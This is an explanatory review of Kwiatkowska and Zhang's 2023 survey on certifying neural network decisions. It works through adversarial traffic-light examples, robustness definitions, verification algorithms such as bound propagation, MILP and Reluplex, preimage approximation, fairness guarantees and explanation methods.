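# "When to Trust AI": Kwiatkowska and Zhang's 2023 survey on certifying neural networks

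## What the survey asks, and why testing alone cannot answer it

*When to Trust AI* (2023), by Marta Kwiatkowska and Xiyue Zhang, surveys methods for proving that an individual decision by a neural network is correct, and for explaining such decisions. A neural network is a function with many numerical settings, called weights, that a training program adjusts until the function fits a set of examples. Engineers use these networks in cars, diagnostic tools and language software. A network can perform well on average and still make a serious error on an input that barely differs from one it handles correctly. The survey covers what can be guaranteed mathematically despite this weakness.

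Kwiatkowska and Zhang wrote the survey as an invited contribution to FedCSIS, a computer science conference held in Warsaw from 17 to 20 September 2023. Kwiatkowska lectured there on 18 September, and her slides, *When to trust AI…* (2023), contain a definition of trust and some test figures that are not in the survey. According to FedCSIS's speaker page, *Marta Kwiatkowska* (2023), she is Professor of Computing Systems at Oxford and led the development of PRISM, a program for checking models of systems that behave partly at random. Zhang, who took her doctorate in 2022, writes on her Oxford page, *Xiyue Zhang*, that she was a researcher on Kwiatkowska's project there. The University of Bristol now lists her as a lecturer (*Dr Xiyue Zhang*).

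"When to Trust AI" covers certification and explainability. It uses "certification" to mean obtaining a provable guarantee about a network's decision. "Explainability" concerns why the network made that decision, particularly which input features account for it. The survey mostly covers networks already trained on labelled examples, and it leaves out attacks that corrupt the training data.

### What it means to trust a system

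Kwiatkowska's lecture defines trust as "willingness to depend on and be vulnerable to the actions of another party". Trust in this sense is an attitude that people can hold with or without good grounds. Kwiatkowska called it subjective, quick to lose and difficult to rebuild. Sound engineering can supply the grounds, and she included in it rigour, standards, compliance and safety assurance processes. She compared the present with the late nineteenth century, when "red flag" laws governed early motor cars. Both the vehicles and the rules had to become fit for purpose before anyone could reasonably rely on them.

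Kwiatkowska and Zhang worry more about too much trust in AI than too little. They write that companies are deploying AI quickly and that people naturally tend to overtrust automation. They cite no study for that tendency, but it matters to their case because if people rely on machines by default, a system's popularity is no evidence that it works. They therefore consider provable guarantees "essential" for high-stakes decisions.

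Kwiatkowska and Zhang model certification on the verification of conventional software, in which algorithms either prove that a program meets its specification or produce a case in which it fails. Industry already uses such tools for hardware, security protocols and distributed computing. Calling certification "essential" still seems a bit strong, because people reasonably rely on many things, such as bridges and medicines, whose safety rests on tests and margins of error rather than on a proof covering every case. Kwiatkowska and Zhang recommend certification only for safety-critical or security-critical uses, because it takes so much computation, and suggest diagnostic methods that need less computation elsewhere. They also assume that assurance needs regulated processes and someone who is accountable, so a proof is only part of what is needed.

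### One pixel and a red light

The networks in the survey consist of layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers z from the layer before, multiplies it by a table of weights W, adds a list of constants b, and passes every result through a simple nonlinear step σ:

new z = σ(Wz + b)

The most common choice for σ is ReLU, which keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. For example, with weights 2 and −1, the inputs 0.5 and 0.8 give 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2, which ReLU keeps. If the first input is 0.3 instead, the sum is −0.2, which ReLU replaces with 0. The last layer of a classifier produces one score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the network's decision.

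Kwiatkowska and Zhang open with a dashboard camera photograph of a red traffic light, which a neural network classifies as red. Changing a single pixel to green makes the network classify the picture as a green light. An input changed slightly so that the network gives a wrong answer is called an adversarial example.

The picture comes from *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2017), which tested the winning entry in a public contest. Nexar had released more than eighteen thousand dashboard-camera images for the contest, each labeled red, green or "no traffic light". The testing program did not use the network's weights, only the scores it returned for submitted images. The program first used an older image-processing technique to find visually distinctive spots in a picture. It then treated the attack as a game between two cooperating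 players, in which one picks a spot and the other picks a nearby pixel and sets its values to their maximum or minimum. A tree search like those used in board-game programs tried many sequences of moves and kept the one that caused a misclassification with the least change to the image.

In her lecture Kwiatkowska summarised the outcome in three figures. The attack cut the network's accuracy from 95% to 0%, it needed 3 pixel changes per image on average, and it took 0.304 seconds per image. The original paper supports the substance, though the numbers don't quite match:

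- Wicker and colleagues put the network's accuracy at "above 90%", and give no accuracy after the attack. They do report an average over all 1,000 test images for the size of the change, which fits with every image having failed.
- They measure that change as 4.85 *dimensions*. A dimension is one colour value, and a colour pixel has three of them, so 4.85 dimensions would come to fewer than two whole pixels.
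- The time agrees: 304 seconds for the 1,000 images.

The lecture's "3 pixels" may come from a second experiment, in which the researchers tried to make the network classify every image as a green light. They excluded the images it already classified as green and succeeded with all 500 that remained, averaging 3.23 changes and 0.21 seconds per image. In one case, changing a single pixel made the network classify a red light as green with 95% confidence. If the slide is wrong, it probably makes the network look slightly more robust than it was.

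The 0% accuracy was measured on images that a program had searched for to fool the network, so it doesn't predict how often a car would misread a traffic light. Kwiatkowska and Zhang call the one-pixel image "arguably an artificial example" and say it is unsafe only if there is no fallback. Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, reuse the Nexar results and concede that a real controller would also use other sensors.

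Wicker and colleagues tried to answer a further objection, that such tricks stop working once a camera moves. They photographed traffic lights in Oxford, altered the pictures to fool the object detector YOLO, printed them, and photographed the prints from several angles and distances. YOLO still classified the lights as ovens, microwaves or television screens. This is decent evidence that the effect persists when the viewpoint changes, although the attack used printed pictures rather than real traffic lights.

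Networks also differ a lot in how easily they fail. On VGG16, a much larger image classifier, the same program had to make 113 changes before the network labelled a great white shark as a tiger shark. Still, the researchers wrote that they had "not yet found a network that is safe".

### What a passed test leaves open

A test runs the network on one input and compares its answer with the correct one. It can show that the network fails on that input, and anyone can check the failure. But when the network answers correctly, the tester has, strictly speaking, learned nothing about any other input.

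Testing every possible change to an image is infeasible. The Nexar images have 112 × 112 = 12,544 pixels, and each pixel can take about 16.8 million values (256 levels for each of three colours). That makes roughly 210 billion ways to change just one pixel of one photograph, and about 2 × 10²² ways to change two. An attack program is more efficient than blind trial because it tries promising changes first, but if it finds nothing, we can't tell whether there was nothing to find or it looked in the wrong places. Kwiatkowska's slides make the same distinction between "falsification", the search for adversarial examples, and "verification", which rules them out. Falsification is good for attacks but doesn't guarantee safety.

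Testers of ordinary software face this problem too, but they can read the code, find a condition the programmer forgot, and write a test for it. In a neural network, as Kwiatkowska put it, the corner cases are unseen examples rather than missed conditions, so testers can't find them by reading the code.

Testing is still useful. If a network classifies 1,000 randomly chosen road images without an error, we can conclude with 95% confidence that its error rate on such images is below about 0.3%. That bound applies to new images drawn in the same way, but not to images from an unfamiliar country or images picked by an opponent. Kwiatkowska and Zhang grant that statistical estimates of robustness are fast and often sufficient, but they warn that these estimates may be unsound and spend most of the survey on proofs.

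### Writing down the property

A proof needs an exact statement to prove. Nobody has a formula for "this picture shows a red light", so researchers settle for something weaker that they can write down: inputs that are very similar should get the same answer. Kwiatkowska and Zhang define this property, local robustness, for a network f, an input x with correct label y, and a distance ε:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε, the class i with the highest score fᵢ(x′) is y

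In words, the network must give the label y to every input within distance ε of x. An input x′ within that distance that gets another label is an adversarial example.

The small p stands for how distance is measured, and the choice matters. Suppose a toy classifier has two inputs and outputs "red" when they add up to at least 1 and "green" otherwise. For the input (0.9, 0.7), the sum is 1.6, so the output flips once a change lowers the sum by more than 0.6.

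| Distance measure | What it counts | How far the answer is safe |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | largest change to any one value | 0.3 (lower both values by 0.3) |
| L2 | straight-line distance | about 0.42 |
| L1 | sum of all changes | 0.6 |
| L0 | number of values changed | changing one value can already flip it |

The traffic-light attack is tiny in L0 but large in L∞, because it changes very few values, each by a large amount. A correct proof that no image within an L∞ distance of 0.01 fools the network (with colour values scaled from 0 to 1) would therefore not rule out the attack. Wu and colleagues note that their guarantees do not extend to L0, the measure they use to report the Nexar results.

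The numbers in the right-hand column for L∞, L2 and L1 are maximal safe radii. The maximal safe radius of an input is the largest ε within which no change alters the decision, which is the distance to the nearest adversarial example. It is too hard to compute exactly for a real network, so researchers bound it from above and below. Any adversarial example gives an upper bound, because the radius can be no larger than the distance to that example. Wu and colleagues show a traffic sign whose classification changes from "go right or straight" to "go left or straight" when the image is altered by an L2 distance of 0.88, so the safe radius for that image is at most 0.88. A proof gives a lower bound. If someone proved that no adversarial example exists within 0.2 of the same image, the radius would have to lie between 0.2 and 0.88, and a better attack or a better proof would narrow the gap.

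The survey's formula for local robustness uses the correct label y, whereas the maximal safe radius is based on the label the network assigns to x. The two notions therefore agree only where the network classifies x correctly. A network that misclassifies an image can still have a large safe radius around it.

Local robustness is one kind of specification. A specification consists of a precondition, which defines the allowed inputs, and a postcondition, which defines what the output must satisfy. The network meets the specification if every input that satisfies the precondition produces an output that satisfies the postcondition. For local robustness, the precondition is "x′ lies within ε of x" and the postcondition is "y has the highest score". Formal verification uses an algorithm to try to prove that the network meets its specification for all the allowed inputs at once, or to find a counterexample.

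Whether the specification captures what people care about is a separate question that no algorithm settles. Kwiatkowska and Zhang include a photograph of a confusing real road sign in Alaska to illustrate that traffic-sign recognition is hard to specify as well as to solve.

### Certifying a decision and certifying a product

The survey uses "certification" in a far narrower sense than regulators, who use it for the approval of a whole product, such as an aircraft or a medical device. A certificate for the traffic-light image would establish that the network classifies that image and every image within ε of it as red. It would not establish that the camera was pointing at the right light, that the next frame could also be certified, or that the car would brake.

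Wu and colleagues mention that one could assess the network as a whole, rather than single decisions, by computing the robustness of many test images and taking the average. Each value in that average may be backed by a proof, but applying the average to future images is still a statistical inference, with the same weakness as testing.

Kwiatkowska stated that the safety of decisions is only part of the assurance process, and that validation has to accompany verification. After a failure, there must be evidence of what happened, and someone must be accountable for it. A certificate can be part of that evidence, but it cannot show who was responsible for using the network.

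### Sound and complete verifiers

Two standard terms describe a verifier's guarantees. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a correct yes or no. Kwiatkowska and Zhang define soundness loosely, calling a verifier sound "if the algorithm returns True and the verified property holds". The definition should say that if the algorithm returns True, then the property holds. Taken literally, their wording would make a verifier unsound whenever it gave up on a problem. That is not what they mean, since they go on to discuss methods that are sound but incomplete.

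Soundness makes a certificate worth having, but it is easy to achieve on its own, since a program that answers "unknown" to every question is sound. Completeness is harder to achieve in practice because the exact methods in the survey can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. An engineer with only an hour may therefore get more proofs from an incomplete verifier, which sometimes gives up, than from a complete one that doesn't finish in time.

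## How algorithms prove that a decision is safe

Kwiatkowska and Zhang group verification algorithms by where they start. Forward analysis starts from the allowed inputs and works out which outputs the network can produce. Backward analysis starts from the acceptable outputs and works out which inputs lead to them. The survey illustrates both on one small network, with two inputs, four neurons (units that each compute a weighted sum and apply ReLU) and two output scores:

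z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

z₃ = ReLU(z₁ + 3z₂), z₄ = ReLU(−z₁ + 2z₂)

y₁ = z₃, y₂ = −2z₃ − z₄

Both inputs lie between −1 and 1, so the allowed inputs form a square. The goal is to prove that y₁ is at least y₂ everywhere in this square. Running the network on the input (1, −1) gives z₁ = 0, z₂ = 2, z₃ = 6 and z₄ = 4, so y₁ = 6 and y₂ = −16. The property holds at this point, but a proof has to cover every point in the square.

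### Bounding each layer in turn

Bound propagation computes guaranteed limits on each layer's values, from the inputs to the outputs. On the square, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both lie between −2 and 2. A ReLU leaves values unchanged if their range is entirely positive and returns zero if it is entirely negative. Here the range includes both signs, so the ReLU is undecided ("unstable" in the literature).

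The algorithm encloses an undecided ReLU between two straight lines. If h is the number entering the ReLU, and l and u are its lower and upper limits, then

α·h ≤ ReLU(h) ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's bent graph, so with l = −2 and u = 2 it is h/2 + 1. The survey sets α to 0, which makes the lower line flat at 0. Therefore z₁ lies between 0 and (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1, and z₂ lies between 0 and (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1.

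Adding straight lines gives another straight line, so these limits pass easily through the next weighted sum:

z₁ + 3z₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + 3(x₁ − x₂)/2 + 3 = 2x₁ − x₂ + 4

The right-hand side is largest at the corner (1, −1), where it equals 7. The sum can't be negative, so the input to the ReLU of z₃ lies in [0, 7]. The same steps give [−2, 4] for z₄. The ReLU of z₃ therefore returns its input unchanged, and only z₄ needs another pair of lines.

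At the output, Kwiatkowska and Zhang get [0, 7] for y₁ and [−17.4, 0] for y₂. Exact arithmetic gives a lower limit of −17⅓ for y₂, which the survey rounds down, and the true minimum is −16. These loose bounds still prove the property, because they show that y₁ is at least 0 and y₂ is at most 0.

This property is easy to prove without propagation, though. A ReLU produces y₁, so y₁ is never negative, and y₂ subtracts two non-negative amounts from zero, so it is never positive. The proof also works only because the property requires y₁ to be at least y₂, rather than strictly greater. Both scores are exactly 0 on the quarter of the square where x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are both zero or negative, so a real classifier would need a rule for ties there.

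### A property that the bounds cannot settle

This method fails on a harder property, which is not in the survey. Suppose we want to prove that y₁ is at most 6.5. The true maximum is 6, so the property holds.

The crudest method gives each neuron a separate interval. Both z₁ and z₂ lie in [0, 2], so z₁ + 3z₂ could reach 2 + 6 = 8. But z₁ = 2 requires the input (1, 1) and z₂ = 2 requires (1, −1), so they can't both happen at once. Straight-line bounds keep track of how each neuron depends on the inputs, which lowers the limit to 7. The remaining error comes from the bend in the ReLU. At (1, −1) the true value of z₁ is 0, but the upper line allows it to be 1.

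Neither method proves or disproves the property. Both are sound but incomplete. Changing α doesn't help, because the limit on y₁ uses only the upper lines. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced CROWN, a widely used form of bound propagation that chooses the lines separately for each neuron and also handles smooth curves in place of ReLU.

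Abstract interpretation, a framework borrowed from the analysis of ordinary programs, makes the same trade-off between speed and precision through the choice of a shape. The algorithm encloses all the values a layer can take in a simple shape, computes a shape that encloses the next layer's values, and at the end checks whether the final shape lies inside the acceptable outputs. Kwiatkowska and Zhang list three kinds of shape in order of increasing precision:

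- **Intervals** give each value its own range. For the pair (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂) they give a square with sides from −2 to 2.
- **Zonotopes** write each value as a constant plus multiples of shared variables that range from −1 to 1. For the same pair they give a diamond inside that square, which excludes the impossible combination (2, 2).
- **Polytopes**, which are regions with flat sides, also allow linear constraints on the shared variables.

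More precise shapes take more computation, and even a precise shape may enclose outputs that the network never produces.

### Splitting the problem into cases

Splitting on the sign of x₁ + x₂ settles the harder property. If the sum is zero or negative, z₁ is exactly 0 and z₂ is at most 2, so y₁ is at most 6. If it is zero or positive, z₁ is exactly x₁ + x₂, and only z₂ still needs its upper line:

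y₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂) + 3(x₁ − x₂)/2 + 3 = 2.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 3

This also has a maximum of 6, at the corner (1, −1). The two cases cover the whole square, so y₁ never exceeds 6, and running the network at that corner confirms that it reaches 6.

The choice of split matters a lot, even for four neurons:

| Method | Upper limit on y₁ | Proves y₁ ≤ 6.5? |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 8 | no |
| Straight lines | 7 | no |
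| Straight lines, split on the sign of x₁ − x₂ | 7 | no |
| Straight lines, split at x₁ = 0 | 6⅔ | no |
| Straight lines, split on the sign of x₁ + x₂ | 6 | yes |

Branch and bound automates this. The algorithm keeps a list of regions, takes one, splits it, bounds each part, and discards the parts where the bounds prove the property. It also runs the network on individual points to look for a counterexample. If we had asked whether y₁ is at most 5.9, the point (1, −1) would have been one. The process is complete if it splits on ReLUs, because once every ReLU in a region is decided, the network is linear there and standard software can compute its exact maximum.

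*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2019) showed that earlier verifiers are special cases of this scheme that differ in how they split and how they bound. The survey describes two of its splitting rules, one for inputs and one for ReLUs. Both quickly estimate how much each candidate split would tighten the bounds and choose the best. The tool ReluVal splits the inputs to which the output is most sensitive. *Fast and Complete* (2020) computes bounds by running quick incomplete methods on many cases in parallel, so adding case splitting to a fast incomplete verifier can make it complete.

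### Encoding the network exactly

The earliest complete verifiers instead translated the whole network into constraints and passed them to a general solver. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, gave each undecided ReLU an on/off variable δ, which must be 0 or 1. For z₁, writing h for x₁ + x₂, the constraints are:

z₁ ≥ 0, z₁ ≤ 2δ, z₁ ≥ h, z₁ ≤ h + 2(1 − δ)

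With δ = 0 the first two constraints force z₁ to be 0, and with δ = 1 the last two force it to equal h, which are the two cases of a ReLU. To prove a property, one adds its negation, here y₁ < y₂, as a constraint and runs the solver. Any solution is a counterexample, and if there is none, the property holds.

The encoding is closely related to the straight-line bounds. If δ can take any value between 0 and 1, adding the two upper limits on z₁ gives 2z₁ ≤ h + 2, or z₁ ≤ h/2 + 1, which is the upper line from before. Requiring δ to be either 0 or 1 makes the method exact but also slow.

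The solver therefore benefits from good bounds before it starts. The small network needs only three on/off variables, because bound propagation has already decided z₃. Tjeng and colleagues compute rough bounds first and refine a bound only if that could still decide a ReLU or otherwise tighten the encoding. In one experiment on images of handwritten digits, the average time rose from about 3.5 to 58 seconds when they computed bounds over all possible images rather than only those near the image being checked.

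*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, to handle ReLUs. The algorithm gives each ReLU two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows values that don't match the ReLU function. Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on a tiny network whose output equals its input for inputs between 0 and 1, and look for an input that gives an output of at least 0.5. Every variable starts at 0. The algorithm raises the network's output to 0.5, which leaves one ReLU with an input of 0 and an output of 0.5. Fixing that mismatch breaks an equation in the layer before, and fixing the equation sets the network's input to 0.5. This breaks the equation for the other ReLU, so the algorithm sets that ReLU's input to −0.5, which satisfies all the constraints.

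That search needed no case splitting. In the experiments, Reluplex split a ReLU into its on and off cases only after five attempts to repair it, to limit splitting to the few ReLUs that keep needing repair.

### Why exact methods can take exponential time

Each ReLU is either on or off, so a network with n of them has up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns. Each of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues checked has 300 ReLUs, which allows up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns. An exact method can avoid checking most of these only if its bounds rule out many patterns at a time.

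A cleverer algorithm is unlikely to remove the difficulty altogether. Katz and colleagues proved that finding a counterexample is NP-complete, which places it among a large family of problems for which nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case. Their proof shows that a neural network can encode 3-SAT, a standard member of that family. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to find true/false values that satisfy all of them. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, one ReLU can evaluate a clause with parts q₁, q₂ and q₃:

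1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

The result for a clause equals 1 if at least one of its parts is true and 0 if none is. "Not C" is 1 − C. The results for n clauses add to n exactly when all the clauses hold, so a verifier that can decide whether the output reaches n can also solve 3-SAT. Extra ReLUs keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.

This result concerns the worst case. In practice, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs decided all the others. But checking one of their properties took more than 1.5 million splits across 41 networks.

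### Searching for the maximal safe radius

The methods so far check a region that someone has chosen in advance. Wu and colleagues instead approximate the maximal safe radius. They use a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a score can change as the input changes.

In the small network, if neither input moves by more than t, then y₁ changes by at most 6t and y₂ by at most 16t, so the gap between them shrinks by at most 22t. At (1, −1) the gap is 6 − (−16) = 22, so y₁ stays larger than y₂ as long as t is below 1. The estimate is exact here, because the scores tie at (0, 0), which is at distance 1. For a large network the known constant is usually larger than necessary, which makes the guaranteed radius too small.

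Such a guarantee covers a whole neighbourhood, so Wu and colleagues need to check only the points of a grid. If the grid is fine enough for the neighbourhoods to cover everything between its points, the nearest adversarial example on the grid is at most half a grid cell's diagonal farther away than the true nearest one.

Wu and colleagues search the grid using a version of the two-player game from the traffic-light attack. The game's tree search gives an upper bound on the radius. For the lower bound, they use A*, a route-finding algorithm. At each step, A* explores the grid point with the smallest sum of the distance already travelled and the least distance that could remain, which is calculated from the Lipschitz constant. Both bounds are valid whenever the search stops, and longer searches can bring them closer together.

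The time needed grows exponentially with the number of input values, and an image has thousands. The guarantee also depends on the estimate of the Lipschitz constant. If that estimate is too low, the decision may change within the radius reported as safe.

### Working back from the outputs

Backward analysis computes a preimage, the set of inputs that lead the network to a given set of outputs. For the survey's property, the acceptable outputs are those where y₁ − y₂ is at least 0. Substituting the formulas for the two scores gives z₃ + 2z₃ + z₄, so the condition on the last hidden layer is

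3z₃ + z₄ ≥ 0

The next step back crosses two ReLUs. A ReLU has no unique inverse, because it turns every negative number into 0, so the exact method considers each on/off pattern separately. When both are on, z₃ = z₁ + 3z₂ and z₄ = −z₁ + 2z₂, and the condition becomes 2z₁ + 11z₂ ≥ 0, together with the constraints that both ReLUs are on. Each of the four patterns gives a polytope in terms of z₁ and z₂. Crossing the first layer splits each polytope into four, and the resulting 16 together cover the whole input square, which proves the property a second time.

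Many of the 16 pieces are empty or overlap. The square divides into five triangles that meet at its centre, and the network is a single linear formula on each of them. A tool called SyReNN computes such divisions. A linear formula takes its largest and smallest values at corners, so checking the corners of every triangle is enough to find the network's range. For y₁ the values at the corners are 6, 3⅓, 2 and three zeros, which confirms the maximum of 6. Kwiatkowska and Zhang classify SyReNN as backward analysis because its result describes the inputs, although it works through the layers from first to last.

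Computing exact preimages runs into the same exponential growth as other exact methods, so researchers approximate them. An over-approximation contains the whole preimage and perhaps some other inputs. This is useful for ruling out danger. If it contains every state from which a controller could steer into an obstacle, all states outside it are safe. An under-approximation contains only inputs that are certain to be in the preimage, but it may miss some.

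The survey describes three methods for approximating the preimage. Dathathri, Gao and Murray use a logic solver to find simple formulas that approximate it layer by layer, although the running time can still grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Kotha and colleagues run bound propagation in reverse to compute over-approximations. The inputs may have no useful limits at first, so their algorithm has to tighten its bounds repeatedly. Kwiatkowska and Zhang developed the third method with a colleague, and it computes under-approximations.

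### Proving a proportion

Sometimes a property fails on part of the input region, and an engineer wants to know how large that part is. Quantitative verification proves that the property holds on at least a proportion p of the region, measured by volume:

(volume of the inputs with the property) ÷ (volume of the region) ≥ p

An under-approximation can prove that at least a given proportion of inputs have a property, because every input it covers has that property. An over-approximation may also include inputs that lack the property, so it can't prove a minimum proportion.

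*Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023) builds its under-approximation from the straight-line bounds of forward analysis. The algorithm computes a linear lower bound on y₁ − y₂. The inputs where this bound is at least 0 form a polytope, and the property certainly holds for all of them. The algorithm then splits the region where random samples suggest the most volume is missing, and repeats the calculation on each part. The samples only guide the search, so an unlucky sample can slow the search but can't make the guarantee false. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) later extended the method to over-approximations.

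On the small network, Kwiatkowska and Zhang set p to 90%. The first polytope covers only half the square, on one side of the line x₂ = 1.82x₁. One split at x₁ = 0 raises the coverage to 94.3%, which is enough to prove the requirement. The uncovered 5.7% is a thin triangle with corners at (0, 0), (0, 1) and roughly (0.45, 1).

The earlier proofs established that the true figure is 100%, so the gap comes from the method, not the network. Flat lower lines, which the survey used for bound propagation, would have given a lower limit of exactly 0 everywhere and covered the square at once. The method probably missed them because of the smoothed volume estimate that guides it. That estimate counts a point with a limit of exactly 0 as half covered, so the flat lines score no higher than the sloping ones on the full square.

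A proportion of volume also treats all inputs as equally likely. A property proven for 94.3% of a region may hold for a smaller share of the inputs a system receives in use, since those may cluster in the remaining 5.7%. Working out how often the property holds in use requires a probability for each kind of input. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) adapts case splitting to verification problems stated in terms of probability.

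## What experiments on trained networks found

The survey's case studies cover images, video, text, fairness and explanations. Kwiatkowska and Zhang call their topics representative but "by no means exhaustive", and Kwiatkowska co-authored the study behind every case. Each result concerns particular networks and inputs, most of them small by current standards, so we can't infer from them how robust neural networks are in general. Another group might have chosen examples on which these methods do worse, although several of the survey's results are already unfavorable to the methods.

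### Images and video

In a study whose journal version appeared in 2020, Wu and colleagues applied their game-based search to a photograph of a "keep right" sign from GTSRB, a standard collection of German traffic signs. The search proved that no change within an L2 distance of 1.463 alters the network's classification. The nearest misclassified image it found was at a distance of about 3. It is unknown whether the network misclassifies any image between these two distances.

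The study's traffic-sign images have 48 × 48 pixels, or 6,912 colour values between 0 and 1. A certified distance of 1.463 spread evenly over all of these values changes each by about 0.018, which is four or five of the 256 brightness levels. If only one pixel changes, the distance is just large enough to cover a switch from pure red to pure green (√2, or 1.414) but not one from black to white (√3, or 1.732).

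The same method did much worse on a handwritten 4. After a few iterations, Wu and colleagues had proved the image safe only to a distance of 0.012, while the nearest known failure was at 2.84. That distance of 0.012 allows one pixel to change by three brightness levels, so the certificate is close to useless. Each step of the search for a lower bound took minutes at first and could take hours later. With a fixed number of steps, the gap between the two distances widened as the researchers let the algorithm alter more of the image.

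A radius certified for one sign also may not hold for another. Wu and colleagues divided a "speed limit 70" sign into ten groups of pixels, ranked by their influence on the network. In each of the five most influential groups, changing a single pixel was enough to change the network's answer. One of these changes had an L1 distance of about 0.79 from the original image. L2 distance is never larger than L1 distance, so the sign's safe L2 radius is at most about 0.79, roughly half the radius certified for "keep right".

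Wu and Kwiatkowska extended the method to video in 2020. Their network used VGG16 to extract features from frames and an LSTM, which processes sequences, to combine them over time. They perturbed the optical flow, the estimated motion of each pixel between consecutive frames. On clips of human actions, such as a hammer throw, the upper and lower bounds converged much as they had for images. The guarantee covers changes in apparent motion. Kwiatkowska's slides list many other natural distortions of video, including brightness changes and rotation.

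### Word substitution in text

A network that processes text first turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Training tends to give similar lists to words used in similar ways, so researchers can measure the distance between words and look for a safe radius. La Malfa, Wu and colleagues did this in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (2020) for networks that classify news stories or label texts as positive or negative.

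In one example from Kwiatkowska's slides, the network labelled a story about Dell leaving part of the Chinese computer market "sci-tech" with 53% confidence. The search found replacements that changed this label for 47 of the story's 48 words. In another story, labelled with 86% confidence, it found none for any of the 42 words. Not all the replacements were synonyms, though. One turned "dell" into "parsons", which changes the subject of the story, so the change of label isn't necessarily a mistake.

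Kwiatkowska and Zhang conclude that standard networks are very brittle to word substitution, which "may make their certification unworkable". If a network misclassifies a text very close to the original, only a tiny radius around the original can be certified.

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska raised a more basic objection in *The King is Naked* (2021), published at a conference in 2022. They observed that most research on language defines robustness as giving the same answer after a minor change to the text, but some minor changes should alter the answer. Adding "not" to "the film is good" reverses its meaning, and a network that ignored "not" could still pass every synonym test. In their experiments, networks trained to withstand word substitution were not robust to changes in syntax and meaning. They proposed testing networks with sentence templates for phenomena such as negation and sarcasm.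 I find this objection persuasive because a better verifier would still prove the wrong property.

### Similar people, similar scores

Individual fairness requires that similar people receive similar outputs. Benussi, Patane and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks*, state it with two numbers, ε for how similar two people must be and δ for how far their scores may differ:

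for every pair x, x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε, |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ

This is much more demanding than local robustness, which concerns the neighbourhood of one input, because the guarantee has to hold for every possible pair of similar people. Benussi and colleagues bound the network's nonlinear steps above and below with piecewise-linear functions over the whole input space, then pass the result to a mixed-integer solver, which returns a certified upper limit on the difference in scores.

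This definition depends heavily on the distance d, which Benussi and colleagues learn from data. One of the distances they use is the Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to differences in features that vary widely and accounts for correlations between features. If two people are far apart under the learned distance because of something that shouldn't matter, the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

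The survey reports certified bounds for networks of several widths and depths on two standard datasets, Adult (census records used to predict income) and Crime (statistics on communities). The bounds rise with ε, as expected, because a larger ε includes all the pairs a smaller one does and adds more. The size of the bound for a particular network is more useful, since an engineer can compare it with a tolerance. Even with a small bound, similar people may get different decisions. With δ = 0.1, two similar applicants could score 0.48 and 0.55, and a cutoff of 0.5 would reject one and accept the other.

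Benussi and colleagues also added the fairness requirement to training. They report networks "orders of magnitude fairer" than those from earlier methods. Others have since pursued certified individual fairness through training, as in *Correct-By-Construction* (2025).

### Explanations that come without a guarantee

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, explains a decision by giving every input feature a score. The method starts from a baseline input x′, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the actual input x. Along the way it averages how steeply the output f rises with feature i, and multiplies this by the total change in the feature:

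IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

We can work this out for the score y₁ of the four-neuron network used earlier, at the input (1, −0.5). With (0, 0) as the baseline, y₁ equals 4x₁ − 2x₂ along the whole line, so the slopes are 4 and −2. The first input is credited with 1 × 4 = 4 and the second with −0.5 × −2 = 1, which add up to the full output of 5. With (1, 1) as the baseline, the first input is credited with 0 because it doesn't change along the line, and the second with −1.5 × −2 = 3. The user's choice of baseline therefore leads to quite different explanations of the same output. Neither explanation gives a limit on the network's output away from its line.

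LIME (2016) and Anchors (2018), both by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, instead alter the input at random and record the network's answers. LIME fits a simple linear formula to those answers and reports the formula's weights as the explanation. Anchors searches for a rule, called an anchor, under which the answer rarely changes, such as "these three words are present". An anchor's precision is the probability that the answer stays the same when the rule holds and the rest of the input varies at random. Its coverage is the probability that the rule applies to a randomly altered input. Both methods rely on sampling, so they can miss a rare combination of changes that reverses the answer.

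### Explanations that guarantee the decision

A robust explanation is a set of features that, when fixed, guarantees the decision however the other features vary within a stated range. The size of the smallest explanation depends on that range. For example, the toy classifier described earlier outputs "red" when its two inputs add up to at least 1. Suppose the input is (0.9, 0.7). If each input may vary by 0.2, the answer is always red and the smallest robust explanation is empty. If each may vary by 0.5, fixing either input is enough, so there are two equally short explanations. If each may vary by 1, we have to fix both, so the explanation is the whole input.

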